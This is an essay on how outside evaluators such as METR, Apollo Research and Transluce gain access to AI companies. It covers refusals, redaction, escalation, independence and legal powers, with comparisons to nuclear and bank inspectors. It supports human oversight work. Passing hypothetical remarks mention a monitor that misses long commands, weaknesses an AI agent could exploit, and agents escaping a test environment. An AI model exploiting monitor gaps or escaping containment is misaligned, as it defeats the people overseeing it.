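In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI also promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, and directs them to particular channels. It runs an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. These measures are valuable for someone who has decided to make a complaint, but an employee who is only answering an evaluator's question may not think of it as raising a concern, and may not be sure that the promise applies.

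A host that wants its staff to talk can remove much of this uncertainty by giving them written guidance, with examples, on what they may discuss with observers, and by naming someone to decide doubtful cases quickly. Anthropic encouraged its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, which is a good start but could leave a nervous employee unsure where the limits are. The access agreement could also require the host to notify observers when it dismisses or reassigns one of their contacts, and to explain why to an independent member of its board.

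Observers can also look for signs of fear by recording how many employees approach them unprompted each month and how often interviewees want to check with someone before answering. A fall from five approaches to two could easily be chance, but a fall from 30 to five after a dismissal probably isn't.

### What a refusal is evidence of

Observers rarely learn for certain why a host refused a request, but they can estimate how much the refusal should change their minds. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious problem, and they ask to see its incident log. If hosts refuse such requests 60% of the time when there is a serious problem, and 20% of the time when there isn't, for ordinary reasons such as cost and secrecy, then a refusal should raise the observers' estimate from 10% to 25%.

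Now imagine 100 hosts in this position. Ten have a serious problem, and six of them refuse. The other 90 have none, and 18 of them refuse. Six of the 24 refusals therefore come from hosts with a serious problem, so a refusal raises the probability from 10% to 25%:

P(problem | refusal) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

The refusal is evidence of a serious problem, but a host that refuses is still three times as likely not to have one. Four of the ten hosts with a problem agree to the request, as do 72 of the 90 without one. If a host agrees, the probability of a problem therefore falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%, before anyone has read the log.

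The 60% and 20% are invented, and observers would have to make their own estimates. The ratio between them determines how informative a refusal is. Almost every host will refuse to give customers' names, so the ratio for that request is close to one and a refusal means very little. If observers ask how many alerts staff closed without reading, the ratio may be much higher, because the answer contains few secrets and an honest host has little reason to withhold it.

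Observers can often learn more by revising a refused request to meet the host's objection. If the host refused to share a log because it contains employees' names, observers can ask for a copy without the names. Suppose that half of the hosts with a problem refuse the revised request too, but only 5% of the others do. Of the 24 hosts that refused the first time, three with a problem and on average 0.9 without one refuse again, so the probability that a host refusing twice has a problem rises to about 77%. Observers would learn almost nothing by repeating the original request, since the same lawyer would presumably give the same answer.

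Readers can make this inference only if they know what the host refused. Transluce has promised a log of requests and answers, which will give readers some evidence even about material that Transluce never sees. Without such a log, readers can't tell whether observers forgot to ask for something or the host withheld it.

A useful log gives the date of each request, the claim it concerns, the host's answer and reason, and any alternative the host offered. It should also include requests that observers narrowed or dropped after an informal warning, because otherwise the host could keep refusals out of the log by making them informally. Observers can distort the record too, by demanding unreasonable amounts of access and then complaining about the refusals. Readers can allow for this if the entries are specific enough and the host cannot redact them.

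A host can weaken this evidence by refusing everything. If it would refuse whether or not it had a problem, both rates are 100% and the probability stays at 10%. This works best when the host adopted the policy before it knew what observers would ask, when comparable hosts refuse too, or when it has a reason that covers every request, such as a secrecy law. A ban on one category works the same way. Since OpenAI's exclusion of Slack apparently applies to all four assessors, it reveals little about any particular conversation there.

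Refusing everything works much less well when competitors grant the same requests. A host with a serious problem then has more reason than others to adopt a blanket policy, so adopting one is evidence of a problem. A blanket refusal is also hard to explain if the host opened the same records three months earlier. A host without a problem also loses by refusing everything, because it gives up the chance to bring the probability down to 5%. Observers can make the tactic harder to use by agreeing with the host at the start on a short list of requests it will always grant. If the host later refuses one of these, it breaks the agreement and cannot cite a general policy as the reason.

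## Publishing and escalating findings when the host can redact

Observers who have seen the evidence may still be unable to show it to anyone. An AI company is unlikely to open its most sensitive systems to observers without a contractual right to redact their reports before publication. Observers therefore have to negotiate what the host may remove, how quickly it must decide, and what they can tell readers about the removals.

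### From draft to published report

The host normally reads the draft first to check the facts. This helps because outsiders misread unfamiliar systems, and an engineer may know of a setting that explains an apparent failure. But the host can also argue about tone and conclusions. METR (2025) says that it obtained more evidence while reviewing Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, and that both the report and the review went through several revisions. Someone who reads only the final versions can't tell which changes came from new evidence and which from persuasion. Observers can guard against this by asking for comments in writing, keeping the first draft, and stating in the published report where a comment changed a conclusion.

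If a finding describes a weakness that an attacker or an AI agent could exploit, the host also needs time to fix it. Software security researchers commonly allow 90 days, but an AI company can sometimes repair its monitoring within a day, as Anthropic did during METR's pilot. Without a deadline, the host could delay publication by never finishing the repair. Once the deadline passes, observers can publish that the weakness exists and how severe it is, without the details that would help someone exploit it.

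Redaction should come after the accuracy check, so that the host doesn't present a factual dispute as a matter of secrecy. Ideally, the host marks specific passages and gives a reason for each, and the observers then propose wording that protects the secret but keeps the finding. This can be quick. METR published its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic one week after its staff finished working there. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would make redactions temporary, which suits technical secrets because competitors often discover them independently within a year or two.

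When observers cannot prove a fact, or cannot publish it on their own authority, they can ask the host for an attestation, like the one OpenAI gave about its transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. An attestation is weaker than direct observation, but the company takes responsibility for it, and others can hold the company to it later.

The strength of an attestation depends on its exact wording. "We did not train the model on its reasoning" is a much stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having done so". After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out, including details and specific language from a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. But readers who cannot see an assurance's wording cannot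 judge its strength, so observers should try to secure the right to quote any attestation they rely on.

The host usually responds once the report is out. In the most useful responses, the host says which findings it accepts, what it will change and by when. Observers need some right to come back and check, because otherwise they would have to rely on the host's statement that it has fixed everything.

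### How the publication terms differ

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 protect the observers' findings in different ways:

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | Main protection | What observers can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR controls its methods and conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended significantly on it |
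| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Employees' statements, unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can prove them independently | OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable | The conditions and limits of the work, including a refusal to attest |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Transluce has editorial control, and a board committee receives the full findings | What it requested, what OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

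Apollo's protection depends heavily on the word "merely". Most unfavourable findings about a company's safeguards also contain something confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a permitted reason for a redaction it wanted anyway. Apollo can test the reason by offering a version without the confidential detail. For example, if OpenAI wants to remove "the monitor misses commands longer than a certain length", Apollo could offer "the monitor has a serious gap that an agent could find". OpenAI would find it hard to object to the second version on grounds of confidentiality.

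Editorial control also does not guarantee that an outside monitor can publish all its evidence. Transluce decides what its report argues, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions, which Transluce acknowledges could keep it from sharing the full evidence for its claims. METR was in a similar position at Anthropic, where it controlled its conclusions but not which evidence it could publish.

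The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on released models but failed on that one, the public report could describe only the good results. OpenAI has an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but internal models are often the most capable ones a company has, and its staff may already be using them. A better clause would let Transluce publish the results when OpenAI releases the model or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.

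Because Transluce announced the restriction in advance, readers will at least know not to take silence about internal models as reassurance.

### What a statement of limits tells the reader

All three organisations can describe the limits of their own work. This right is cheap for an honest host to grant, and without it a heavily censored report can look complete. Readers still have to be careful about what they infer:

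| Statement by the observers | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The host redacted nothing" | The host did not remove anything from the final text | Whether the observers saw everything, or left things out themselves |
| "The redactions did not affect our conclusions" | The observers stand by what they published | Whether the remaining evidence would convince someone else |
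| "This conclusion depends on redacted evidence" | The public evidence is not the observers' full case | How strong the missing evidence is |
| "The host refused us this record" | The observers did not check it | What the record contains |
| "The host declined to attest to this" | The company will not formally vouch for it | Whether it is true |

Observers can say whether removed evidence mattered because they have read it, but for a record they never saw, they can only name the claims they had to weaken or drop. During METR's work at Anthropic, for instance, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment. Readers therefore know that nobody outside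 the company has verified the split, but have no finding in either direction.

The statement "The redactions did not affect our conclusions" is ambiguous. It could mean that the observers would have reached the same conclusions from the public evidence alone, or only that the host didn't make them change their conclusions. The statement can be true in the weaker sense even if the host has removed all the evidence for the report's main claim. Observers should say which they mean.

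Readers can't reliably judge how bad the redactions were from the observers' tone. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators who want to keep their access may describe a damaging redaction politely, or not comment on whether it was justified. A standard form for reporting redactions would help, because answering the same questions about every redaction looks less like an attack on a particular host.

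### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the clearest test so far of what happens when outsiders get very good access but the host can redact their findings. METR set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than outsiders or the company can assess the risks.

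METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included metrics from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

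Anthropic could still decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

#### The conclusion and the public evidence

Most of METR's team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

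The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

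METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

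The public version therefore lacks much of the strongest evidence, including the measures METR relied on most. Some of the weakest evidence remains, including informal emoji polls in which staff rated themselves about 12 times faster at their own work with the best internal model. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a better reason than most, because a report warning about the pace of AI development would partly defeat its purpose if it helped competitors go faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 it judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report justified on balance.

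Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had explained why this kind of loss matters. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Scientists who can read the evidence can form their own view, find out which evaluators are competent, and notice when a company has hired a friendly one. Publishing the evidence also lets companies learn from one another's safety practices, which they find difficult to share privately.

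By that standard, the November assessment is much weaker than the Hugging Face investigation, which Cotra helped to carry out. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the Hugging Face report would be about as good as her own. That is not true of the November assessment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so another competent team might have read it differently.

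Her argument about companies learning from one another is less persuasive here. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help its competitors become safer, but details of its algorithmic progress would mostly speed up their development. The case for publication is therefore stronger for evidence about safeguards than about research methods.

#### The earlier risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

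METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which was consistent with 1.97 but could reasonably have led a reader to imagine 1.3.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

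Anthropic's redaction right did not stop METR from publishing this criticism, or an earlier one. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and its questions were too coarse. These are good signs about how Anthropic has used the right so far, but they don't show that it would allow METR to publish a finding that could stop a product launch.

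#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not dispute the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, broadly agreed with the conclusions. White called the redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" but gave no date for lifting them.

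Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR was right, since Anthropic has seen everything METR saw and more. It would be stronger evidence if the conclusion were entirely unwelcome to the company. A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before may worry the public, but it could also appeal to investors and recruits.

### The escalation ladder

Observers need a way to escalate if they think a redaction hides something important or if they find a danger that can't wait for publication. Transluce's agreement specifies that disputes about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the OpenAI Foundation's board and provides independent oversight. If that doesn't settle the dispute, Transluce can also raise its concerns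 with the committee directly.

The contact can clear up a misunderstanding or chase a late reply, but usually can't overrule the company's lawyers or security staff. Many disputes should still end at this stage, because they are about wording or a reply delayed while someone is on holiday.

Executives can waive the redaction right, since it belongs to the company, and they can order staff to open a system or repair a flaw. Nothing obliges them to do either, and they have the most to lose from an embarrassing report. Observers who go to them should bring a specific proposal, such as a replacement sentence, so that a refusal is easy to record and explain.

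A board committee can question executives and, if it has authority over releases, delay one. The committee at OpenAI will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it will see the results on internal-only models without relying on management's summary. This may be the most valuable protection in Transluce's agreement. But the terms Transluce announced don't require the committee to answer, act or publish anything. Its members also oversee the organisation being assessed, so outsiders have to trust them too.

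Government is the only escalation step whose power comes from outside the company, but that power depends on which part of government is asking. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White refused on 4 December, citing the same commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a committee.

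Byrne's argument is stronger. Showing the material to a few members of parliament would not speed up any competitor unless someone leaked it, and Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting them read it in a supervised room. If the company refuses again, it will need a different reason. Commons committees can formally order someone to produce papers, but they have very little power to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company.

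Representative Casar's letters to Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents were likewise only requests. A subpoena from the US Congress is a legal order, and Mowshowitz agrees with the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should use one to obtain what Anthropic knows. He also praises the company for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions in exchange for the report. These positions are in some tension, because if cooperating with METR led quickly to a subpoena, other companies might decide not to record such information or not to invite outsiders in. Still, if a legislature never asks for the evidence, the company decides what the legislature may know.

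Even a successful subpoena would give the evidence to Congress, not necessarily to the public. Observers may be unable to take their findings to an official if their confidentiality terms forbid it and no law overrides those terms. An access agreement can solve this by naming a government body that may receive unredacted findings in confidence. A technical agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, would be a more natural choice than a parliamentary committee. The agreement should also let observers skip steps in an emergency, so that they don't have to wait a week for the contact to reply if, for example, agents are escaping from their test environment.

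### How to read a redacted report

METR (2026) applied a useful set of tests to the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It examined what kind of information the company had removed, whether the stated reason was sound, whether the redaction balanced the company's interests reasonably against the public's, and whether it mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, and METR thought these labels appropriate.

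Only someone who has seen the removed text can apply all of these tests. Other readers should look for a reviewer who has seen it, and check whether that reviewer commented on each redaction or only on the redactions in general. The number of redactions is not very informative, because a single redaction could remove a footnote or the main result.

A report without redactions may still leave out a great deal. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A host that writes its own report can avoid redactions by never including the sensitive material, so readers should look for claims without visible support as well as blacked-out passages.

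Judging each conclusion separately also helps, since redactions rarely affect them all equally. In METR's November assessment, public evidence supports the acceleration in benchmark scores. A reader can see that the estimate is 1.9 and that other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and conclude that progress has probably sped up, though by an uncertain amount. The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration relies much more on METR's judgement, so a reader who thinks highly of METR might reasonably accept that AI caused most of it but ignore the exact figure.

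The public can examine almost none of the evidence on bottlenecks. Mowshowitz concludes from the assessment that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. He also thinks METR implied that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish. He may be right, but the withheld evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it, so readers shouldn't assume that all of it supported the same conclusion. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

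## Keeping observers independent and able to stay

METR's worry that it could lose access by criticising redactions is one of several pressures on observers who work with a host for a long time. Others come from money, friendships and the prospect of a job. Observers may give in to these pressures without lying, by dropping a line of questioning that annoys people or accepting an explanation too quickly, and readers of their report would never know.

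### Money, jobs and access

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership by AI companies, and other significant business with them. METR takes no money from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, it accepted free model tokens for the November assessment and used most of them for data analysis. This is a small conflict of interest if the tokens only cover the assessment, but it would be a larger one if METR came to depend on them for its other research.

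Commercial evaluators have more ordinary conflicts of interest. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it named, Accenture, had announced a partnership in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services based on it. Accenture may well meet Anthropic's test, because it is so large that it hardly depends on any one partner, but it would struggle to meet the Forum's rule about other significant business.

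The Forum's members have ties to the industry too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes its twelve organisations as closely linked through shared funders, overlapping boards and people who move between them and AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms. It finds that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the rules are lenient about friends and family, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

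The pending job offer is probably the most serious of these gaps, because AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits, and observers spend months showing the host how good they are. It is also fairly easy to close, since an access agreement could require observers to report any job approach from the host within a day and to stop work on the assessment if they want to pursue it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

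Bak-Coleman also points out that no conflict policy can remove the hope of future access. An evaluator with one main host depends on keeping that host, which gives the host leverage when they negotiate terms. METR (2026) drafted the September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR signed off on the result. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one staff member. METR published these terms at the top of the summary. Two months later it had much better terms, but it still needed Anthropic's agreement each time.

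### The case that METR cannot be a check on Anthropic

Amodei's pledge named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Four days later, Gyges (2026) said in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Accountants generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if the same standard applied to its staff and managers.

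The financial argument concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR, but concedes this can't be proved.

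Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges accuses Amodei of lying when he compared METR to a bank regulator. The essay gives good reasons to think the comparison is misleading, but no real evidence that Amodei meant to deceive.

METR had claimed less for itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post written well before the pledges, says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". This defends METR's honesty, but it also supports Gyges's complaint about how Anthropic presented the arrangement.

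METR's conduct since then is better evidence of its independence. It publicly disputed Anthropic's risk report in November, and it drew attention to the redactions. An organisation that simply wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But neither step threatened a product launch.

The social ties are hard to avoid because the field is small. Most people who could find an obscure flaw in an AI company's monitoring have worked at such a company or have friends who do, and a rule that excluded them all would leave observers who are impartial but easy to fool. A more practical rule would keep people with close personal ties to a company off its assessment and have outsiders review the rest of the team's work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR should do this, since it would cost little and would either rebut the charge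 or show which staff need to step aside.

The point about numbers is harder to answer. METR has six people at Anthropic, and teams of the same size at five companies would take 30 of its roughly 35 employees. Anthropic has brought in other evaluators, which helps, but those evaluators also need people with rare skills.

The lack of legal authority may be the most important objection, though Gyges calls it the least important. METR could fix its other problems by hiring staff, changing its funding and moving office, but Anthropic could still ask it to leave. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR also has political critics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out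 how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. The officials who would have to act on an evaluator's findings may therefore distrust it even if it has no ties to its host.

### Nuclear resident inspectors and Davis-Besse

US nuclear inspectors have most of what METR lacks. Under long-standing federal rules, a plant's operator must give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a reactor to shut down and limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, traditionally to seven years.

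None of this prevented a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure coolant at that spot. The corrosion had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

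The inspectors knew about boric acid deposits and filters that kept clogging, but did not recognise them as signs of corrosion. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion, and that the agency's inspections and assessments of the operator had given it inaccurate and incomplete information. In 2006 the operator, FirstEnergy, accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million.

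The NRC's headquarters also hesitated to use its powers. In late 2001, after cracks appeared at similar plants, its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had allowed this largely to limit the company's financial losses. The commission's chairman disputed the finding.

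A secure right to stay therefore does little if observers can't interpret what they see, or if their superiors are reluctant to issue an expensive order. Rotation wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a newcomer knows less about what is normal at a plant. But AI systems change so quickly that seven years is far too long for one posting. Observers might move after a year, with a few months' overlap so that their successors can learn the systems.

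### Resident bank examiners

Amodei's own comparison was with banking, where the record is no more reassuring. In 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in the London Whale affair. The bank had about 65 resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and roughly 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

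A US Senate investigation reported in 2013 that the unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The OCC received reports showing many of these breaches, but its examiners did not follow them up. JPMorgan also left data about the losing portfolio out of some regular reports, and the OCC learned how large the positions were from the press. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified the unit as a risk and planned examinations of it in 2008 and 2010, but carried out neither.

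JPMorgan provides a comparison for Gyges's staffing objection. The bank had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 2,500 per examiner. If Anthropic has 6,000 employees, METR's team of six has one observer per 1,000, a better ratio. But JPMorgan's examiners failed mainly because they didn't pursue warnings they already had, and more people would not necessarily have changed that. The ratio also overstates METR's coverage, since AI agents now do much of Anthropic's work.

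In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people and found that staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised, feared contradicting their superiors, and watered down their findings to reach consensus. One employee said that capture had become visible within three weeks. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that capture could appear even in a placement as short as METR's first pilot at Anthropic, which also lasted three weeks.

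Regulators are captured when they come to serve the interests of the companies they regulate. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture, such as a bank examiner's hope of a better-paid job at the bank, from cultural capture, in which examiners gradually adopt the outlook of the people they see every day. Cooling-off periods deal with material capture. Cultural capture is harder to prevent because examiners may not notice it, and because bank staff are more willing to talk to examiners who are sympathetic.

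Beim's findings suggest that observers need protection from their own managers as well as from the host. The leaders of an evaluation organisation negotiate access, so they have more reason than the team on site to avoid conflict with the host. METR and similar organisations could let team members publish a dissent or take it to a board member who isn't involved in negotiating with companies.

### Where a right to stay can come from

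Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners could at least stay on after they had found something. Observers at AI companies have weaker rights, and how weak depends on where the rights come from:

| Source of the right | Who can end it | What observers can do if shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company, at any time | Tell the public, as far as their confidentiality terms allow |
| White House accord | The company, which signed voluntarily | Appeal to the company's board or to the administration |
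| Contract | Either side, under the agreed terms | Go to court, or publish under an agreed exit clause |
| Law | The legislature or a court | Ask a regulator or a court to enforce access |

A company that goes back on a pledge mainly risks embarrassment, which it can reduce by pointing to a weaker promise it has kept. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI did this in November by citing the White House accord instead of Altman's pledge.

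#### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

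1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The third layer gives outsiders a recognised role, which is progress, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws and that Amodei called it "a start".

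Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also fails to define who may act as an evaluator, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from the stricter standards she recommends, but she is still right about the gap. One company could satisfy the accord with a long investigation by hostile experts, and another with a narrow review by the firm that helped design its controls.

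#### Contracts

A contract can fill in what the accord leaves out, but suing over a breach is a poor remedy for an evaluator. Courts usually award money for losses, and an unpaid evaluator loses very little money when it loses access. A lawsuit could also take two years, and the evidence would go out of date in the meantime. The contract would help more if it set a minimum term, continued access during a notice period, and required the company to announce that it had ended the arrangement and why.

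The company would have a stronger reason to keep observers if the contract were with someone whose business it needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. A large customer or an insurer could similarly require observers, and the company would then lose a sale or its insurance if it sent them away.

#### Laws in the EU, California and Illinois

The European Commission has the strongest civilian powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from their providers. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or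 recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company cannot simply dismiss such an evaluator, but the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give nobody a right to be stationed in its offices. Those articles cover models on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before release, as well as purely military systems. Companies can therefore argue that a model their own staff have used for months is still in development, even though observers often most want to examine such models.

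California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it gives officials no power to inspect a company. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for OpenAI, which Basu reports was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

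The annual audit in Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to a right to return, because outsiders have to come back each year even if the company disliked the last report. The audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to examine.

An audit can be compulsory without being useful. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

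### Permanent public supervisors

Some researchers would have the state do the monitoring. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, proposes public supervisors with powers to gather information and wide discretion in using them. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* explains that bank supervisors can review internal documents, interview employees at any level, evaluate new products before they reach the market and require changes. Wills would let AI supervisors delay, prohibit or reverse the deployment of a model.

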